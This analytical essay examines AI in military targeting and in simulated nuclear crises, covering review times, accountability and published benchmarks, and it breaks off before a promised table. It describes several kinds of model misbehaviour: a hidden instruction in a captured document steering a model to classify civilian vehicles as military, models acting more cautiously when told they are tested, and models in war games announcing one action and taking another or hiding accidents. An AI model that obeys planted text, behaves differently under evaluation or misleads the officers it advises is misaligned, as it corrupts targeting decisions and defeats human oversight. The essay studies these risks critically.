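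Written reasons also give a reviewer something to check. A reason such as "left the warehouse at 04:10" is useful if the commander can open the footage from 04:10 and has time to watch it.

### The arithmetic of pace

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. RUSI notes that it remains unclear how much human oversight there was, so the table shows how much time different arrangements would allow if staff did all their checking on the day of the strike. The right-hand column uses the average for the first 38 days.

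| Who checks the targets | At 1,000 targets a day | At 340 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| One commander, without a break | 86 seconds each | About 4 minutes each |
| Five commanders who divide the list, without a break | About 7 minutes each | About 21 minutes each |
| A cell of 20 people, all working without a break | 29 person-minutes each | 85 person-minutes each |
| The same cell in two 12-hour shifts | 14 person-minutes each | 42 person-minutes each |

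Analysts' time cannot substitute for a lawyer's review. Twenty analysts can work on 20 files at once, but if one lawyer has to read every file, that lawyer has 86 seconds for each, however many analysts there are.

These figures are not actual review times, because staff prepare many targets long before a war, and several cells and headquarters share the work. If a cell of 20 spent two person-hours on each of 1,000 planned targets, it would finish in 13 eight-hour days. On the day of the strike, it would only have to check whether anything had changed. So a force that chooses when to start a war can review its opening list properly. Time pressure is greater for targets that appear after the fighting begins, like the lorry. Early preparation can also miss errors, as it did with the school in Minab, whose false entry had been in the database for years.

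The best-known claim about actual review times concerns Israel's Lavender database. Pigman cites the finding by +972 Magazine and Local Call that officers often approved its recommendations in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Twenty seconds is long enough to read a name and a score, but not to study the intercepts behind them. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the same reviews would take 18,500 hours.

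The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants, but its denial did not cover how long officers took to approve strikes. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the army's principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, which a 20-second approval would also satisfy. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong. Relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the way officers used Lavender to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders would need the system's logs to settle how long officers took.

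If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision came earlier, when someone senior set the threshold score for approving a target. This would also explain why personnel who distrust AI in an experiment might still approve its targets quickly in a war. An officer ordered to approve every target above that threshold has little reason to deliberate, whatever they think of the software.

### Who should answer for preventable mistakes

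Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the Pentagon should answer for such mistakes. American strikes in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Crootof blames both on people who read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Crootof argues that AI can multiply such errors, but that most of them are preventable if the military designs its decision process around the weaknesses of both people and machines.

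One of Crootof's examples shows how hard it can be to apportion blame. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output. Both cannot be right about the label, but both describe a crew that had data pointing to an airliner and failed to use it under stress, which supports Crootof's emphasis on the process.

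The strongest reply is that AI can recommend targets faster than people can check them carefully. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, says in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) that AI now recommends targets faster, in some ways, than "the speed of thought". To illustrate the change in scale, Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany compare a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. At that rate, an office that could check 100 targets a year would receive a year's work in two days. However careful its staff are, the number of targets would limit how closely they could check each one.

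This is a good reason to involve the institution earlier, but it does not shift responsibility to the software. People chose to buy a system that produces 50 targets a day, declined to hire more reviewers and set the number of strikes. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* similarly argues that control is exercised mainly during design, and that live oversight cannot reliably make up for a badly built system. The officials who set the pace, as well as the officer who had 86 seconds to decide, should therefore answer for its foreseeable effects.

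The law makes that difficult, because an honest mistake may leave nobody criminally liable. Crootof adds that victims have no right to a remedy for an accident, and proposes compensating them without requiring proof of a crime. Payments would also give the military a financial reason to prevent mistakes, if the money came out of its own budget and the amounts were large enough for commanders to notice.

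### Remedies and how to test them

The simplest remedy is to have analysts record their own judgment before they see the model's. The aircraft experiments worked this way. It takes longer, so a force might reserve it for targets near homes or for strikes on individuals. The file could show the original image, its date and at least one source that the model has not processed, to provide independent information. Analysts could spend some shifts working without the model to preserve their skill.

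Shereshevsky and Shany also suggest changing the law. One option is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would be easier to apply in a hurry than an open-ended judgment of proportionality. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

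An armed force can test whether staff catch a model's errors by hiding known mistakes in an exercise. Testers would give staff several hundred past cases, including 100 in which the target later turned out to be civilian, and allow two, ten or 30 minutes for each. Some staff would work without AI, some would see the model's recommendation first, and some would decide before seeing it. A language model would write persuasive reasons for half of its false targets and give only a label for the rest, to show whether fluent text makes errors harder to catch. This trial would assess people and machine as a single system, as CSET recommends.

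The testers would count how many false targets staff approved and how many real launchers they rejected, because rejecting real launchers also leads to deaths. With 100 false targets, a measured catch rate of 90 per cent would be accurate to within about six percentage points. If the catch rate fell sharply when staff had less than 30 minutes per target, the force would know to allow at least that long. At 30 minutes each, a cell of 20 people split into two 12-hour shifts could check 480 targets a day, and a commander who wanted 1,000 would need more than twice the staff.

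Testing whether officers are free to refuse a target requires records from real operations, because refusing one in an exercise puts nobody's career at risk. The records should include how often officers refused, how often a superior overruled them, and what happened afterwards to those who refused. If officers approved 10,000 nominations and refused three, either the nominations were extraordinarily good or the officers were not checking them. The share of hidden mistakes they caught would help to show which.

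## Whether language models give reliable and lawful advice on the use of force

No armed force has published error rates for the language models it uses in targeting, so the public evidence comes from researchers who tested ordinary commercial models on invented or historical military problems.

Language models answer questions about the written rules on the use of force fairly accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models answered about 95 per cent correctly and the weakest 81 per cent. One question describes a strike on a valuable target that would probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precaution. A commander already knows those rules and needs to know whether 15 deaths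 would be excessive for this particular target, which the question doesn't test. The benchmark is therefore a good basis for rejecting models that score poorly, but gives only weak grounds for trusting the advice of those that score well.

### A simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 choose when they can order strikes themselves. Each simulation begins when an invented country, Oceana, launches a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour, Eastland. One model plays all six countries in the simulation. In each of 14 turns, every country picks up to three actions from a list of 30 and may also send messages. A separate model summarises the consequences after each turn.

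Half of the 30 actions are strikes. Five hit military targets, such as an airbase, five hit "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power station, and five hit civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The law of armed conflict has no dual-use category, because an object either is a military objective or isn't. A strike on a power station may be lawful, but the attacker must carefully consider the harm to civilians. Deliberately striking a refugee camp breaches the rule of distinction. The list includes a warning that this strike would cause extensive civilian harm, so a model that chose it had not mistaken the camp for a military target.

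Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and calculated four measures:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation.
- The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets.
- Mean tolerated harm is the average number of expected civilian deaths per strike, counting only strikes on civilian and dual-use targets.
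- Maximum tolerated harm takes the deadliest of those strikes in each simulation and averages the results.

Suppose a model strikes a bridge, a power station and a hospital, with 5, 10 and 210 expected deaths respectively. The hospital counts as one civilian strike, and the bridge and power station count as two dual-use strikes. The model's mean tolerated harm is 75 expected deaths per strike, and its maximum is 210.

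Scoring strikes by expected deaths comes from American practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike that planners expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. Drinkall set the score for each kind of target by averaging the deaths in three of the deadliest recorded attacks on such places between 2015 and 2024. The scores rank strikes by severity but don't predict how many people would die. They are also rough, as the paper gives a refugee camp 86 expected deaths in one list and 64 in another.

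| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 1.50 | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About a third | About a sixth | About two-thirds |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 16.83 | 14.77 | 17.43 |
| Mean tolerated harm, turns 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| Mean tolerated harm, turns 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 0.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
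| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 | 16.0% | 12.7% | 47.3% |

All three models chose civilian targets, but rarely. Llama, which did so most often, averaged fewer than four civilian strikes out of 252 possible actions (six countries with three actions each over 14 turns). Even a small rate matters to a force that strikes hundreds of targets a day.

Llama made nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o's count was not clearly different from either. The three models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. Llama also scored highest on both measures of harm, though only its lead over GPT-4o was statistically significant. Civilian strikes are so much deadlier than dual-use ones that a few of them raise a model's average, so the harm measures are not independent evidence.

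Drinkall concludes that the choice of model was the main predictor of legal and moral risk, so a force that buys a model is also choosing how much of that risk to accept. The region made little difference, but the stage of the crisis seems to have mattered at least as much as the model. Across all three models, the share of turns with a civilian strike rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four turns to 25.3 per cent in the last five. Gemini, the most restrained model, hit civilian targets more often late in a crisis than Llama did at the start. A force that tested a model only on the opening hours of a war could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

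The design may exaggerate the differences between models. Because one model plays every country, an aggressive model faces five equally aggressive neighbours. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged violence. No people played the game, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. The models also acted as national leaders, whereas an officer using Maven would ask for help with a particular target.

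### Earlier and later tests

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts, who played a war game in 48 teams. The game was a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models then simulated similar teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts. The game has no best answer, so a difference from the experts isn't necessarily a mistake.

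The models' response to instructions is more worrying. When the researchers added three priorities from the president, including avoiding escalation of the crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, but they chose some of the options for holding fire less often. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's choices. A commander could not have relied on these models to adjust their advice as ordered.

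Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used nearly the same crisis but let five models answer in their own words. They asked each model for a recommendation 20 times and compared every pair of answers. Their inconsistency score runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gives a score of about 0.08, while changing a text's meaning gives about 0.37. They used 0.25 as a cautious threshold for a difference in substance, and all five models showed inconsistency at that level.

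In one pair of answers that scored 0.73, GPT-4 first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now, then advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against the militia boats. Both answers also proposed talks through the United Nations. A good staff officer might offer either plan, so inconsistency does not prove that the advice is bad, but a commander who asks once will see only one plan. The answers were more consistent when the researchers asked about a specific incident, which suggests that narrow targeting questions may produce more consistent advice than broad strategic ones.

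Later work has also found wide differences between models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. A small version of Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when playing the United States. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a test based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Drinkall could not have detected this kind of bias because he used invented countries.

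*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the later test closest to targeting. It gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan of action. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a scenario tested compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied at 31 to 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. In most violations, the model had failed to notice that a legal limit applied.

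Asking a model to reason step by step before answering raised legal compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. How often a model refused to answer was a poor indicator of its judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused in 18 per cent of the scenarios and Claude in 8 per cent, yet Claude had the better record of legal compliance.

Small gaps between these scores mean little, because three language models marked the answers against checklists written by military lawyers. On a sample of 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, were marking their own answers as well as each other's. The gap of more than 50 points between the best and the smallest models is far too large for marking errors to explain.

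The strongest models of early 2026 gave mostly lawful advice when they had a complete and accurate description of the situation, but officers deciding whether to strike a target rarely have one.

### How a model can mislead an officer

A model may invent a fact. If an officer asks why the lorry ranks first, the model might reply that a drone filmed the lorry firing on Tuesday, when no such footage exists. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research showing that inconsistent answers can expose inventions, because a model that is guessing often gives a different answer the next time. The officer could ask again in a new conversation, and if the second answer puts the firing on Wednesday, there is good reason to doubt both. But a model can repeat the same false detail every time, so the officer can confirm the claim only by checking the footage.

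Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. One officer might ask for "vehicles that could be launchers" and get twelve, while another asks for "possible launchers among the vehicles" and gets nine. If the lorry is on only one list, whether anyone examines it depends on wording that neither officer thought about. Shrivastava and colleagues reworded their crisis without changing its meaning and turned off the randomness in the models' answers. The recommendations still differed in more than their phrasing.

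An officer's suspicion can also shape the model's answer. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models adjust their answers to what users believe. If an officer writes "confirm that the lorry is a launcher", the model might mention its length and its early start but leave out Monday's photograph of pipes on the back. The officer could then mistake their own guess for independent confirmation. This would strengthen the habit of seeing what one expects, which Crootof blames for two American strikes in Afghanistan. Asking "what is this vehicle, and what evidence points the other way?" is safer.

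False reports worsen a model's military plans more than missing information does. Li and colleagues scored the military quality of each plan from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with complete information. Removing 40 per cent of the information lowered its score to 0.74, while replacing 40 per cent with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources lowered it to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction. If one informant says a lorry carries rockets and another says it carries pipes, the officer needs to hear both reports, but a model may pass on only the first.

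An enemy can exploit this. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and can mistake one for the other. Suppose soldiers capture a delivery note with a line in small print telling any computer that reads it to classify the farm's vehicles as military. A human translator would find that line suspicious, but a model might follow it. The enemy could use the same trick to hide a real launcher, or to provoke a strike on civilians and then publicise the deaths.

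An update can change a model's behaviour without anyone at a headquarters noticing. If the old version ranked doubtful vehicles last and the new one leaves them out, officers who used to see twelve candidates might now see five and conclude that there are fewer enemy vehicles in the area. The military can also cause such a change itself by compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer. When Li and colleagues compressed the smallest version of Llama they tested, its legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, while the quality of its military plans fell by a smaller proportion. A force that checked only whether the compressed model still produced workable plans could miss most of the damage.

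### Misalignment and tests that models recognise

Misalignment differs from the mistakes described above because a misaligned model pursues aims its users did not set. If a company trains a model by rewarding answers that officers rate highly, the model might learn to seek high ratings instead of accurate targets, and so leave out doubts that officers find irritating. Random checks might catch ordinary mistakes but miss misalignment, because a misaligned model could behave well whenever it expected a check.

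No public evidence shows a model in Maven behaving in a misaligned way. Ordinary errors are a better-documented danger in targeting and deserve most of the testing effort. Misalignment still matters because it affects how much anyone can learn from tests.

Chupilkin measured how a model's answers change when it is told that it is being tested. He asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost, and civilian and military casualties. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that the researchers were testing its alignment with human values.

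The sentence mentioning a test reduced average willingness from about 21 points to 7 and lowered it in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 27 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; the weight they gave to civilian casualties did not clearly increase overall. International law ordinarily forbids a war for this purpose, however likely it is to succeed, so the lower scores were also closer to lawful advice. An evaluator who used only prompts that mentioned a test would have thought the models considerably more peaceful than they were when the test was not mentioned.

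An obvious test may not reveal how a model will rank targets in routine operations, which is what an armed force wants to know. The result does not show that the models were hiding anything, since people also behave better when they are told what they are being tested on.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely, but acknowledges that this argument would be weaker if the models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, though mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.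 They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

Neither document assesses a targeting system. But if the company that trains a model and an outside reviewer both have doubts about what its tests can detect, a military customer should not treat a good test result as proof of how the model will behave in use.

### What a fielded system adds

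Defenders of military use can fairly object that nobody plans a strike by typing a question into a chatbot alone. A fielded system can add retrieval, in which software finds the relevant records and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then cite the 04:10 footage, and the officer can open it. Ordinary programs can compare coordinates with the no-strike list and calculate the blast. Trained users know not to ask leading questions. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) relays a similar view from earlier researchers, who saw value in these models for military decision support, but only as aids to human operators.

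These additions should prevent many of the failures described above. Retrieval makes made-up claims less likely and easier to spot. A program that checks the no-strike list would stop a recommendation to hit a listed hospital, however the model arrived at it. Such a program and a military lawyer would together probably stop most of the civilian strikes in Drinkall's study.

But retrieval can also supply a false record, like the one that listed the school in Minab as a military site, and a model that cites it will look well informed. The no-strike list protects only the places on it. Retrieval also gives the model more documents to read, and any of them might contain instructions planted by an enemy. Users' training can also become outdated when the next version of the model arrives.

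An armed force could also train a model further on its own records and doctrine. Lamparth and colleagues warn that such training makes some choices more likely but does not guarantee any of them. The training may lower the error rate, but the force would have to test the finished system to learn by how much.

### Testing the system officers use

A useful evaluation would test the version of the model that officers use, inside Maven, with the same records, instructions and checking programs. Testers could use past cases with known outcomes, as in the trials proposed earlier, but run each case several times and change one thing at a time. They might reword the question, have the officer state a mistaken belief, insert a false report, or hide an instruction in a document. For each change, they would count how often the system recommended a civilian object as a target, missed a real launcher,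 or cited something that did not exist.

Running the same cases without retrieval, and then without the checking programs, would show how much protection each one provides. It would also largely settle whether tests of bare models exaggerate the danger. If the bare model recommended 40 unlawful strikes in 1,000 cases, such tests would exaggerate the danger if the full system recommended only one, but not if it still recommended 30.

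A test needs many cases because unlawful recommendations may be rare. If a system makes none in 300 varied cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a system making 1,000 recommendations a day would make about ten unlawful ones, which people would have to catch. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without a single failure. Experts would need far longer to prepare these cases than computers would need to run them. Li and colleagues took three to five hours to prepare each of theirs, so 3,000 would take at least 9,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. The military could reuse the cases to test each new version if it kept them out of the models' training data.

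To reduce the effect of test awareness, testers could send old cases through the ordinary interface, mixed with real work, and record the answers without letting anyone act on them. They could run a second set with a notice that it was a test. If the model was much more cautious with the notice, they should rely on the results from the first set. They could also run a new model alongside the old one for a month, hide its answers from officers, and compare both models' answers with what analysts later found.

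Proportionality is harder to score, because competent lawyers may disagree about it. Testers could have five military lawyers judge each case independently. If all five thought the expected harm excessive, a recommendation to strike would count as an error. If the lawyers split three to two, testers could instead record whether the system told the officer that the case was close and needed a lawyer.

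## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check a model's advice in a nuclear crisis against real outcomes. Researchers instead run games in which a language model plays a national leader or an adviser, and they record how often it escalates, meaning it moves to a more severe level of threat or force.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues wrote an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, published a policy brief on it. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and one of five models then played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated early, and none had calmed the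 situation by the end. The researchers found no predictable pattern in the sudden jumps in escalation, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, an unfinished version of GPT-4. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind people prefer.

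### Turning escalation down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (July 2025), Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could reduce escalation in the same kind of game. They used a small model from the French company Mistral, which they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training. They lowered its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, or added fewer than 50 words to its roughly 1,800-word instructions. Actions scored from −2 for peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

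| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any of these changes, about one action in 400 was nuclear, or roughly six across ten simulations. When the researchers asked for thoughts on de-escalation, none of the actions were nuclear. The crisis still worsened over the 14 days, but the score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

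Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user who wants restraint can get more of it from this model, but not that the restraint was wise. The game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up a province without protest would have scored well. Other models may respond less predictably to instructions, as GPT-4 did in the Taiwan Strait game.

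### A tournament of 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. Each game had two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and the other had a much larger army. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

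In each turn, both sides went through three phases before either learned what the other had done:

- In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, its own judgment and whether its opponent's past signals had matched its actions.
- In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
- In the decision phase, it announced an intention (the signal) and then chose an action, which could be different.

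The models chose from 30 actions, described only in words. Payne gave each action a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration counted as 125, and a single strike on a military target as 450.

The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. If both sides launched an all-out nuclear attack in the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a side that launched alone could win.

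Payne also included accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, even an announcement, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The game disclosed the accident only to the side that had it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended.

The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level. Payne's figures include accidents, and the last column counts only all-out attacks the model chose.

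| Model | Nuclear signal (125 or more) | "Tactical use" (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) | All-out war by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% |

In two of the three all-out nuclear wars, the accident rule turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into attacks on cities. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one and a campaign of several battlefield strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario, after being told that the side that hesitated would be annihilated.

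Payne writes that GPT-5.2 and Gemini "proved willing" to reach 1,000, while Claude never did. This is misleading about GPT-5.2, which never chose that level and reached it only by accident. Claude often chose 850, and an accident that raised its choice by two steps would have taken it to 1,000 too, so luck may explain part of the difference.

The models often acted differently from what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but when it chose an action between 200 and 500 on the escalation scale, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that he was surprised by how easily the models "grasped the potential of deception". But the game encouraged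 deception by asking for an announcement and an action separately. The result shows that these models can mislead an opponent when the rules allow it, but not how often they would mislead the officers they advise.

### What the 95 per cent means

The tournament's best-known result is that 95 per cent of the games involved nuclear weapons, but reports disagree on whether the models used the weapons or only threatened to. Axios reported that they used them. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling in its headline, then quotes Payne applying it to tactical use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons. The paper contains both claims, but also reports tactical use of only 64 to 86 per cent for the individual models.

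These figures are compatible because the percentages in the table count sides, while the 95 per cent figure counts games. Each of the 21 games had two sides, so there were 42 sides, 14 for each model. The table's percentages mean that 41 of the 42 sides sent a nuclear signal, so both sides did so in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent.

In the table, 32 sides reached tactical use (level 450), 12 of them played by Claude, 11 by Gemini and nine by GPT-5.2. A game counts if either side reached that level, so 20 games, also 95 per cent, would count if both sides reached it in 12 games and one side did in eight. The exception was presumably the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear signal.

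But this second figure covers more than nuclear use. It counts every action numbered 450 or more, including threats to destroy cities, at 850 and 950. Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear strike three times. If no strike followed in those games, the share with actual use would be 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent. Some of the remaining cases may also have been accidents. The models probably did choose to use nuclear weapons in most games, but 95 per cent is an upper limit.

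Nuclear use was much less common when counted by turn. The two sides made 658 choices over the 329 turns. In the appendix, Payne counts 28 choices of 450 or more before the last turn of a game. Even if every side had also made such a choice on its last turn, the total would be 70, or 11 per cent of all choices.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an article for general readers, reports that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. But in the paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including announcements. For actions of 450 or more, the paper's main text gives 18 per cent and its appendix gives four cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. All these figures support Payne's conclusion that nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down.

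### Deadlines and unused concessions

GPT-5.2 escalated much further, and won more often, in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games and lost every game it played against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight of its games and won six. The median of its most severe action in each game rose from 175 to 900.

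The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the instructions said that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the model's government would be overthrown if the model lost, and "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in global power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

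A contest over mineral deposits is better evidence for the deadline's effect, because its instructions did not mention nuclear weapons. The side that held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover". A test in which the model always has another turn may therefore not show how it behaves at a deadline.

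No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices.

Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", and suggests that the models' training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The instructions encouraged them to see concessions that way. In the alliance scenario, the models were told that backing down would make allies defect, and in the power-transition scenarios, the stronger state was told that backing down would bring challenges from around the world. A state that conceded also tended to lose territory, which decided the winner, and there was no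 reward for a peaceful settlement. A player who cared only about winning would have had little reason to concede. Payne didn't have people play the game, so it isn't clear whether officials would have conceded either.

### Hundreds of thousands of single answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026 by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, has models make a single recommendation instead of playing out a crisis. Two international security specialists wrote the 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 are split equally among decisions about whether to acquire nuclear weapons, how to respond to another country's nuclear programme, and whether to join an arms-control agreement.

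The researchers created 9,514 prompts by putting real countries into the scenarios and adding sentences to some of them, for example that the state's survival was at risk. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, shuffling the order of the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

In escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* found that the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

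These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because they are calculated per answer instead of per game. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. With a 5 per cent chance, it would do so in nearly two-thirds. A low rate per answer is therefore not reassuring if staff would consult the model repeatedly during a long crisis.

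The answers also varied between runs of the same scenario. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. The disagreement was often between non-nuclear options, since "no escalation" and "threaten conventional force" count as different answers.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the deciding country was North Korea. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a country's situation can justify different advice. Three of the models also chose nuclear options more often with the added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes.

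The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show which model gives the best advice. The choice of model mattered more for some questions than others. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different patterns of answers on escalation, but none did on whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

### The same question in Japanese

Language can also change a model's choice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last decision in a ten-round board game about a fictional resource. Each model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch wins the game immediately, and the opponent cannot retaliate. The instructions say the country's leaders expect victory, and mention neither civilians nor morality.

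Touchent varied how badly the country needed to launch, and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often three of the models launched in English and Japanese.

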